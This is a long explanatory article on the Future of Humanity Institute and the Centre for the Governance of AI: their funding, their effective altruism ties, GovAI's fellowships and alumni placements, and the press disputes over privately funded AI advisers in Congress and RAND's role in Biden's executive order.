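# The FHI and GovAI pipeline into AI labs and governments, and its critics

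## The two institutes, their funders and their ties to effective altruism

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a philosophy research institute at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and the university closed it in April 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as part of FHI and is now an independent nonprofit with offices in London and Washington. It works on AI governance, meaning the rules, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and trains people who want to enter the field. FHI never had more than about 40 staff, but it still attracts political argument because former staff and trainees of both institutes went on to posts at AI companies, in the British government and at Washington think tanks.

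Most accounts of FHI come from people who were close to it. Anders Sandberg, who had worked there since 2006, warned in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that his account would be neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, including some who criticised the institute's management. The university answered his questions only with a stock statement. Ough's article was published in Asterisk, a magazine that takes money from FHI's largest donor.

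### FHI's start and growth

FHI's first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who in 2005 gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years. They worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, but also, increasingly, on catastrophes that could end civilisation. Staff took on some projects for the money. The reinsurer Amlin, for example, funded a study of whether insurers create a shared risk by all relying on the same imperfect catastrophe models. Sandberg thought the study useful but "not a natural fit".

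FHI's turn to AI was partly accidental. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. By then FHI had hired its first two technical AI safety researchers, and it raised money much more easily after the book came out.

Sandberg's figures show that FHI's funding rose sharply after 2016. Up to then, the Martin School (the Oxford body that distributed Martin's gift), Amlin and private donors had given it a little over £4 million in total. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the second grant being about three times what the earlier donors had given in a decade.

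FHI used this money to begin training people on a larger scale. In 2018 it opened a Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute, and a scholarship scheme for Oxford doctoral students. It hired staff on contracts of two or three years because Oxford's rules made dismissal nearly impossible, and Sandberg guesses that it offered extensions to about 30% of them. If he is right, most staff left within a few years, and that turnover would have spread FHI alumni to many places whether or not the institute intended it.

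### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a small research field whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, and try to act on what they find. FHI staff helped to start it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, developed its ideas in Oxford with William MacAskill and co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they judge effective. Ord argued early on that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by orders of magnitude, so a donor who picks one without comparing can easily lose 99% of the good the money could have done.

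Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term potential. Longtermism is the view that the wellbeing of future people matters as much as that of people alive now, which makes protecting the long-run future a leading moral priority. Bostrom linked the two in a 2003 paper. He argued that if what matters is total wellbeing, and civilisation could one day spread through space and support a vast number of lives, then each year of delay loses a great deal of potential wellbeing. But extinction would lose all of it, and the resources would last so long that delay loses little by comparison, so it is better to lower the risk of extinction than to hurry. Opponents dispute two of the argument's assumptions: that wellbeing can be added up across people who do not yet exist, and that anybody can tell which present actions lower the risk.

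FHI and the effective altruism movement influenced each other. Ord and much of the movement shifted their focus from global poverty to the long-run future, and FHI began to choose research topics by asking where its work would make a difference that nobody else's would. Still, FHI is older than the movement's organisations, and Bostrom came to these subjects through transhumanism, the project of radically improving human biology and lifespan, rather than through charity. Several people at FHI were central to the movement, but a job there is poor evidence that a researcher belonged to it.

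### The freeze, the email and the closure

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds", and Sandberg wrote of a "gradual suffocation". Staff once counted 308 emails to get a single small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. A large part of the 2018 grant also went unspent because the freeze prevented FHI from using it to hire.

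Ough's interviews cover the other side of the quarrel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once FHI's administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments and left the faculty paying for a forgotten SIM card. These were minor matters, but FHI and the faculty also disagreed about what good work was. The philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might change something. FHI had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it.

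Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he told Bostrom that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty. Bostrom called it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm" and attributed it to an effective altruist culture of extreme openness, which suggests he did not think of that culture as his own.

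Ough also pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional neighbour, had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. That comparison counted against FHI, but it has weakened since the Global Priorities Institute also ceased operations, as reported in the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) of Effective Ventures, a charity that shared the institute's offices.

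In January 2023, Bostrom released an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He did so after learning that it was about to be published; Émile P. Torres, a longtermist turned critic, had found it. In the email, Bostrom asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people, said that he liked the sentence and thought it true, and spelled out a racial slur when describing how most people would hear it. In an accompanying apology, he called the email disgusting and repudiated it, and wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and healthcare leads to unequal outcomes. He did not say whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability, only that the question was outside his area of expertise.

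Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics drives longtermism. The email alone is not enough to show this, since it records one young man's opinion nine years before FHI existed. The apology is stronger evidence, because Bostrom wrote it as director and left the question of genes open. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology. Oxford suspended Bostrom, investigated, and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

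Later that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. The dates partly support his account, because the freeze began more than two years before the email became public. The scandal may also have left FHI with fewer people willing to rescue it, though nobody has produced evidence of that.

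Sandberg thinks FHI did well by picking subjects before they were fashionable and staying with them long enough to build new fields. He thinks long-term funding with few restrictions mattered more to this than large sums did. He says FHI's failures were neglecting university politics, sending colleagues messages that were badly received, and keeping an informal structure after outgrowing it. His list is candid, but it covers only failures of management, while FHI's outside critics mostly object to its ideas.

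### GovAI's path from Yale to London

Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016. He joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program, and in 2018 he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) there. GovAI's website has given 2018 as its founding year, with the Yale and Oxford groups as predecessors. But in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director, Ben Garfinkel, counted ten years since the founding, which dates it to the Yale group, of which he was a member.

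GovAI left Oxford in 2021. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the trigger was Dafoe's chance of a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford would not let him hold both positions, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his position there. Sandberg instead attributes the move to a wish to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI's staff also mentioned lower overheads, but as something they had considered earlier.

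One reader of the announcement objected that an employee of a Google company would now help lead research on how states should regulate such companies. A GovAI staff member replied that anyone with a clear conflict of interest would step aside from the relevant decision. Dafoe later chaired GovAI's advisory board while at DeepMind. GovAI's 2025 report does not list him on the board.

After leaving Oxford, GovAI relied on fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity takes legal responsibility for a project that is not yet a legal entity of its own. Its sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, an umbrella charity later renamed Effective Ventures. GovAI's relaunch notice called the arrangement temporary. It lasted until 15 November 2024, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). Until then,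 according to GovAI's governance page, GovAI ran its own affairs, but the charity's trustees had authority over it and its advisory board's recommendations were not binding.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address what it considers the world's most pressing problems, was also part of Effective Ventures until March 2025. The charity's other projects included Giving What We Can, the grant programme EA Funds, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. It also held a fund for FHI, which contained about £249,000 in July 2023. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had been another donor to Effective Ventures. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and Effective Ventures paid £3.3 million to settle with its bankruptcy estate. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, later found that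 the trustees had met their legal duties. A year after the collapse, the trustees decided to turn all the projects into separate organisations.

In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost double the 2024 figure, partly because of the one-off cost of fitting out the new office. About 60% of the spending went on people, including fellowship participants. Full-time staff grew from around 30 to 40.

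### Money and control

Open Philanthropy supplied most of GovAI's early money. By July 2022 it had given nearly $3 million, compared with just over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $170,000 from EA Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has supported GovAI through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and GovAI has thanked him by name. GovAI's report lists its 2025 funders as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and donors on two giving platforms. The report does not show how much each gave, or whether Coefficient Giving still provides the majority. While under Effective Ventures, GovAI had a policy of taking no donations from for-profit organisations.

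Some of the funding sources have been linked through the charity Effective Ventures. Longview was one of its projects until February 2024, and Giving What We Can, which runs one of the two platforms, was another until August 2024. Tasha McCauley, a GovAI board member, was a trustee of Effective Ventures until March 2024. Two more of the board's five members, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, used to work at FHI.

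A donor that provides most of an organisation's income can close projects by withdrawing its money, so staff have reason to care what it thinks even if it gives no orders. Effective Ventures' trustees listed dependence on Open Philanthropy among the charity's main risks. They wrote that "we work very closely with multiple grantmakers" there, and said they would expect ample warning before any withdrawal. A shared funder also affects which ideas get tested, because the groups it likes grow and others stay small.

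Showing control in the stricter sense, over findings, appointments or advice, requires other evidence, such as grant conditions, vetoes or board seats. The organisations differ on board seats. When 80,000 Hours (2025) announced its new five-member board, one member was a senior programme associate at Open Philanthropy and another was a deputy director at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The positions GovAI listed for its own five board members included none at Open Philanthropy. FHI's history is stronger evidence against such control. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and by the staff's account the request was badly received. Open Philanthropy was the largest donor FHI ever had, but it could not get the freeze lifted or its own grant spent.

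A common funder is also weak evidence of an individual's affiliations. Open Philanthropy has also funded organisations in Washington that have no institutional tie to FHI or GovAI, and a person can spend time at any of these places without being an effective altruist. The same person may have spent three months as a GovAI fellow, received a salary from another Open Philanthropy grant and pledged a tenth of their income to charity, but that has to be established case by case.

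## How GovAI trains people, and where alumni of both institutes went

GovAI now trains more people in a year than FHI ever employed at once. Its main programme is the Seasonal Fellowship, a paid three-month stay in London or Washington for people who want to work in AI governance. GovAI also hires researchers for a year at a time, lends some of them to governments, and teaches an evening course for serving officials.

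### From application to a permanent job

Candidates for the Seasonal Fellowship first submit a written application. GovAI invites some of them to take an automated test of about 20 minutes, gives those who do well a paid remote work test, and interviews the finalists. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* sets no degree requirement. Its criteria include clear writing, relevant expertise, good judgement about research questions and "a serious interest in using your career to contribute to AI governance". GovAI therefore selects for commitment to the field as well as ability, but the criteria don't mention effective altruism.

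Fellows choose their own research project, and each has a supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network. They spend two weeks getting to know the field before settling on a proposal, then meet the supervisor weekly while they turn it into a report, an article or an op-ed. They also attend seminars, question invited experts and comment on each other's drafts. GovAI encourages them to discuss their next job with its staff and contacts. A London fellow receives £12,000 and help with travel costs.

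In 2026 GovAI added an Applied Track in London for people going into operations, communications or programme management. GovAI or a partner organisation proposes each project, and GovAI names the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy among the partners so far. A fellow can therefore spend three months on a project proposed by a government body or by one of two grantmakers that fund GovAI. This probably helps fellows find jobs, because a partner sees their work before deciding whether to hire them.

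The Research Scholar post is a 12-month contract that GovAI does not renew. Outsiders can apply without first completing a fellowship. Selection resembles the fellowship's, with a second interview and reference checks. London scholars usually earn between £75,000 and £95,000, and may spend the year publishing research, advising policymakers or starting an organisation. GovAI's *Research Scholar* page invites readers to recommend candidates, and describes recommendations from its network as "one of our best routes to strong candidates". GovAI then contacts those people and encourages them to apply, which helps anyone already known to the network hear about the job sooner.

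Some scholars go on secondment, a temporary posting in which they work for one body while another employs or pays them. In 2025 GovAI had people at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, where two supported the Strategic Foresight Unit. GovAI describes secondees as its own staff. The host gains expertise it might struggle to hire, and GovAI's researchers learn how a government office works.

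GovAI had 15 scholars in 2025. Scholars who left that year went to AISI, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Others stay at GovAI, such as John Halstead, who was a scholar before GovAI offered him a longer-term research post. By late November 2026 he was its director of research.

A newer scheme pays people a salary for a year while they found an organisation, with about $150,000 in seed money from partner funders. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) notice suggests several possible organisations, including one that would recruit technologists and place them in governments outside the United States, much as the Horizon fellowship does in Washington.

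### The Washington programmes

GovAI ran its first Washington fellowship in autumn 2025, with 13 fellows, and a second in summer 2026, with 17. It has since opened a permanent office in the city. In its November announcement, GovAI (2026) said it hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens.

Washington fellows receive $21,000 and must already have the right to work in the United States. The programme is otherwise much like London's, but it focuses on how the American system makes AI policy, and GovAI describes it as bipartisan. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* notice also says that staff in government offices may be able to take the fellowship part-time on a reduced salary. An official could then be paid by GovAI while working for the government.

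GovAI's part-time course is open to staff in Congress and the executive branch, including interns and military personnel, and to researchers at think tanks. It runs for 12 weeks and takes about five hours a week, three for reading and two for an evening session that participants can attend in person or online. Guest speakers have included White House science policy staff and former employees of leading AI companies. To list the course on a CV, participants must attend nine of the 12 sessions, write a short memo or op-ed and pass an oral exam.

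The course is free. GovAI tries to keep the dinner to $20 a head and tells participants to ask their ethics office whether they may accept it. The fellowship notice has no similar advice about the much larger stipend, although officials have to follow their employer's ethics rules either way. Three cohorts have completed the course, and a fourth is due to finish in December 2026. The participants had policy jobs before they met GovAI, so counting them as GovAI placements would be a mistake.

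### What the placement figures show

Applications for the Seasonal Fellowship rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. The main text of GovAI's annual report gives the number of fellows in 2025 as 81, a 125% increase, which implies 36 in 2024. The director's note gives 74 for 2025, and neither passage explains the difference. If there were 81 fellows, GovAI accepted about one applicant in 220.

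GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni are in a longer-term AI governance role a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, which GovAI defines to include AI safety work outside governance. At that 60% rate, about 49 people from a cohort of 81 would be in longer-term governance roles, or about 44 from a cohort of 74.

Those numbers are projections. GovAI published the 60 per cent figure in early 2026, when no 2025 fellow had been out of the programme for a full year, so it must describe earlier and smaller cohorts. Sixty per cent of the 36 fellows in 2024 is about 22 people. Employers would have to hire more than twice that many from the 2025 cohort for the rate to hold, and GovAI expected about 100 fellows in 2026.

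Even if the rate holds, it does not measure how many careers the fellowship changed. GovAI selects a tiny share of applicants, partly for their commitment to the field, so some fellows would have found AI governance jobs anyway. The fellowship's effect is the difference between 60% and the share who would have found such jobs without it. GovAI has published no estimate of that share. The fellowship would have brought about 8 of the 81 into the field if the share were 50%, and about 32 if it were 20%.

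Individual careers show how hard it is to guess what difference a fellowship made. Calvin Duff built neural networks at a NASA research centre, then spent ten years in the British Foreign Office. He then completed a GovAI fellowship and moved to another at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. With his earlier experience, he might well have found a job in AI policy without either fellowship.

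Several programmes can also claim the same person. *Alumni outcomes*, from ERA, another AI fellowship programme, features a former fellow who calls ERA a turning point in her career. She later became a Research Scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. GovAI lists Microsoft among its scholars' destinations for 2025, so both organisations may be counting the same job.

GovAI could get a better estimate by following applicants who narrowly missed a place, since it already has their work tests and interview results. The comparison would still be imperfect, because some of them will have joined other fellowships. It would also measure only whether people entered the field. A fellow who was going to work in AI policy anyway may leave GovAI with different contacts and ideas about which risks matter, which is closer to what critics of the pipeline worry about.

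### Who counts as an alumnus

GovAI's alumni are people who have finished one of its programmes or left its staff. Affiliates work elsewhere and keep a formal connection with GovAI, whether or not they ever trained or worked there. Board members oversee the organisation. In late November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows, of whom four worked at Google DeepMind and none at OpenAI or Anthropic.

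GovAI sometimes merges these groups in its publicity. In its Washington recruitment notices, it says that its "alumni, affiliates, and staff" have experience in bodies including the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its page listing employers of alumni alone includes the Senate and the Departments of War and Commerce, but neither of these two bodies. Both lists give only examples, so alumni may have worked at either one. Still, the difference suggests that some of GovAI's most impressive connections come from people it did not train. The "experience" may also predate a person's time at GovAI.

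### AI companies

Allan Dafoe founded GovAI, left for DeepMind in 2021, and is now the company's Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance. His move shows that an AI company wanted GovAI's most senior person, but it is weak evidence about GovAI's training because he created the programme rather than going through it.

Miles Brundage worked at FHI from 2016 to 2018 and then joined OpenAI as a policy researcher. He later led its policy research and then became senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He left in 2024 after six years, partly to have more freedom in his research, and warned that neither AI companies nor the rest of the world was ready for the technology. In March 2025 he accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of how it had released its models, in a way that put the burden of proof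 on people with safety concerns. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of the most advanced models.

The evidence on Anthropic is thinner. GovAI lists the company as a destination for its 2025 fellows but gives no names or job titles, so the list cannot show whether any of them hold senior posts. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who works on international policy at Anthropic, has co-written a paper with GovAI researchers and spoken on a panel at GovAI's London office, but that does not make him a former fellow or employee.

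### The British government and the EU code

Jade Leung has had the most senior government career of anyone in GovAI's early leadership. She helped found GovAI and was its head of research and partnerships while it was part of FHI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung* profile. She then became governance lead at OpenAI and later chief technology officer of AISI. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) said she would split her time between the two jobs and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

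Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), published on 23 September, attributed the change to personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of AISI, a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit that directs the government's AI strategy. She is still close to the centre of government because ministers decided in July to move AISI into the prime minister's office. GovAI's website still listed her old posts in late November, so its affiliate pages are an unreliable guide to who holds which job.

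People who see a pipeline from Oxford through the AI companies into government often use Leung's career as their best example. It is a strong example of influence, since she helped to build AISI and then advised the prime minister. It is weaker evidence about GovAI's programmes, because she was a founder and her time at OpenAI may have mattered more to the government than her time at GovAI. She has kept up her connection with GovAI, and in November 2025 she spoke at one of its events in London alongside Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister.

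Markus Anderljung has influenced policy without leaving GovAI for a permanent government job. He worked in the Cabinet Office on secondment as a senior AI policy specialist. Later, as a vice-chair, he helped draft the systemic-risk part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. In 2025, when he was GovAI's director of policy and research, the institute was also advising leading AI companies on their safety frameworks, the policies they use to keep risks from their models below set thresholds. He is now GovAI's principal researcher. A count of alumni in government would leave him out, although helping to draft the code probably gave him more say over the rules than most junior officials have.

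### Washington think tanks

Jason Matheny often appears in accounts of FHI's influence, but his tie to the institute is hard to establish. His official *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) lists Oxford University among his early employers but doesn't mention FHI. He later directed IARPA, which develops technology for American intelligence agencies, and then became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He led White House policy on technology and national security before becoming president of RAND, a large policy research organisation, in July 2022. RAND still listed him in that post in mid-2026. Even if his Oxford job was at FHI, his senior government experience is a more obvious reason for RAND to have hired him.

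Lennart Heim, who studies the computing power that AI development requires, is an adjunct fellow at GovAI. Its team page also lists him as an associate information scientist at RAND and a professor at RAND's graduate school. GovAI listed two papers he co-wrote among its 2025 publications. Anyone counting experts at both RAND and GovAI could easily count him twice.

Helen Toner used to work for Open Philanthropy, GovAI's main funder. She was a senior research analyst there, then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI research affiliate, according to Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* profile. She joined CSET, part of GovAI's network in Washington, when it opened in 2019. She has been its interim executive director since 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. She testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in that role in April 2026. She also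 sits on GovAI's board.

### The overlap with OpenAI's board

Toner and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, were both on the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. At the time, McCauley was also a trustee of Effective Ventures, which still had legal authority over GovAI. In late November 2026, Toner and McCauley were two of the four members listed on GovAI's board, and the list no longer included Toby Ord.

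This closely connects a leading AI company with an organisation that studies how such companies should be governed, but it does not show that GovAI had any part in removing Altman. OpenAI's board had six members, so Toner and McCauley could not have removed him alone. The board said it removed him because he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and both women left OpenAI's board.

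## Privately funded AI staff in government: the press reports and the replies

In September 2023 Politico Europe reported that people with ties to effective altruism had gained influence over the AI plans of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. That is a wider group than the former staff and fellows of FHI and GovAI. A month later Politico's American edition reported on who pays the people who advise Washington's lawmakers on AI. Most reporting since then has been about Horizon and RAND, which share a funder with GovAI but are separate from it.

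### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a Washington nonprofit that trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and introduces them to government offices and think tanks. Horizon pays their salaries once they start work there, with funding for one to two years, and the host supervises them. Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing 35 more for 2026, according to its *Senior Program Associate* notice.

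On 13 October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's article "How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington". Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the article as reporting that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its money reached them through Horizon.

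Several fellows worked for senators closely involved in AI regulation. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into the subject with three senior allies, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled plans to license AI, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

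Lazzaro described this as covert influence. "Covert" is too strong for the placements, since Horizon names its fellows on its website. The funding was harder to trace, because a reader had to follow it from the fellow to Horizon and then to Open Philanthropy. The article concerned Horizon's fellows, not GovAI's, though some people may have held both fellowships.

### How an outside body can pay someone in a government office

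Both Fortune and the Washington Examiner attributed these arrangements to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. That law explains the placements in federal agencies but not those in Congress, which has its own rules.

Under the Act, an agency and an outside organisation sign a written agreement to lend a person for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* allows nonprofits to take part if one of their main functions is offering governments research, advice or education. The borrowing agency certifies that the nonprofit qualifies. The two sides decide how to split the cost, and the agency may pay all of the salary or none of it, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce.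 Borrowed staff must obey federal conflict-of-interest law, which bars them, for example, from taking part in matters in which the organisation they are connected with has a financial interest.

Some of OPM's conditions fit Horizon awkwardly. The outside organisation must have employed the person in a career position for at least 90 days beforehand. Agencies should not offer borrowed staff permanent jobs, and the guidance rules out using the scheme to help people change careers. Congress designed the Act for loans between employers, but Horizon uses placements to help technical experts start careers in policy. None of this proves a breach, since Horizon could meet the 90-day condition during training and an agency can hire a fellow by other routes.

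The regulation lists the bodies that may borrow staff, including executive agencies, the courts and the Library of Congress. It does not name the offices of members of Congress or their committees, although OPM may add similar legislative bodies. Since 1977 the House has barred private money from paying for official business, and it treats free labour like money. The legal basis for fellowships in the House is an exception to this ban. The House Ethics Committee's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022), which reprints a letter of 1990, exempts fellowships that mainly educate the participant and give no undue advantage to special interests.

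A fellow's duties may not directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. The House Ethics Committee's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022) gives the example of a scientist who spends a year with the Science Committee while a drug company pays her salary. The Science Committee may accept her help as long as she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company.

That test is much harder to apply to a foundation. A drug company has products to sell, so an office can usually tell which bills would help it. Horizon sells nothing, and its main funder's interest in AI policy is largely in the policy itself. A Horizon fellow can work on almost any AI bill if "benefit" means money, but can hardly work on AI at all if it includes seeing the funder's preferred rules adopted. The manual doesn't specify which reading is right, and much of the argument over Horizon is about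 that question.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has called it improper for Horizon fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest, and described the arrangement as the AI industry inserting its staff into Congress. That description is imprecise, because Horizon is not an AI company and most of its money has come from a foundation. Stretton set a more careful standard in his earlier testimony to a House committee, *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, where he objected to sponsors who fund fellows to push "a particular policy perspective" while they serve. He did not want to abolish fellowships, which he thought valuable to understaffed offices.

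### What the funder and Horizon answered

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the grantmaker was separate from Horizon and had no say in screening, training or placing fellows. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile conservative article in The New American, reports him as saying that Horizon had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until it could set up its own legal entity and pay fellows directly.

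If Levine is right, Open Philanthropy was not choosing senators' staff. But in his reply he also confirms that the fellowship began as work for Open Philanthropy, and he does not address Horizon's dependence on its money. Open Philanthropy gave $2.9 million to start Horizon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna pay for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave another $11.8 million in 2023.

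Horizon told the Washington Examiner that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions" and that the host organisation entirely directs a fellow's work. It also says it does not screen applicants for ideology. The point about hosts is strong, because offices choose which fellows to accept and a senator can ignore advice they dislike. Some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation, which would be odd if the programme enforced a policy position.

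The reply is weaker on selection. Horizon decides who gets the training and which subjects count, and a programme about AI and biotechnology will attract people who already think these subjects are urgent. Horizon can therefore affect the range of advice in Congress without asking anyone what they believe. POGO set stricter rules for its own fellowship in 2018 and 2019. Fellows agreed not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and staff discussed only employment matters with them. Horizon could easily adopt the second rule, but the first would be hard to write for a sponsor that says it has no policy goals.

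Horizon's supporters also argue that government badly needs the expertise. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) described AI as moving faster than lawmakers could understand it, let alone regulate it. OPM thinks agencies use too few outside assignments and recommends them for hard-to-fill posts, such as those in information technology. Even Stretton accepts that there is a shortage, but he wants Congress to spend more on its own staff. The shortage justifies hiring technical people but doesn't show that a private donor should pay them. A donor who covers only certain subjects makes it cheaper for an office to work on those than on others.

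### Fellows with technology companies behind them

In early December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies had helped to fund the placements of another group of AI fellows in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, ran the programme. It is the natural comparison for Horizon because the fellows did similar work in similar offices, and only the source of the money differed.

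Industry had been paying congressional fellows for decades. POGO's investigations, which Stretton summarised, found that one fellow's salary came from Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory that a Lockheed Martin subsidiary then managed. In 2016 the fellow worked on an energy bill for the Senate committee that oversees such laboratories. An intermediary can hide the real payer even when a fellow fills in the form. Another fellow named AAAS as the source of pay when the money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' group that recommends policies to benefit its members.

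The conflict is clearer when a company pays, since AI rules affect its profits directly. Horizon does not accept corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of donors. That difference is real, but the people behind Horizon's main funder also had a financial interest in AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits personally from that stake, but a charity that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when the company does well.

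The programmes are also less separate than the comparison suggests, because Horizon has helped to pay for the older ones. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* profile lists $150,000 in grants from Horizon to AAAS and $240,000 to the foundation behind TechCongress, another fellowship, whose *Where They're Serving* announced 15 placements in 2026. Anyone who defends Horizon by comparing it to these programmes should mention the grants.

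### RAND and the executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its fourth section required companies building the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests, and owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. In mid-December Bordelon reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts, especially for that section.

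RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had told an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), later pointed out in a letter to Matheny that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee.

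The press accounts differ on how much Open Philanthropy gave. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, put it at $15 million for 2023, and Cruz's letter at $16 million. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* later reported $25 million without saying which years it covered. The first two figures are close enough to describe the same grants, and the third may include later ones.

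A RAND spokesperson replied that the organisation had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that the spokesperson also said RAND exists to research important topics and share its findings. An AI researcher who spoke to Politico thought the statement about recommendations made things worse. The researcher argued that helping officials draft their own priorities is technical assistance, but proposing the priorities is an "influence operation".

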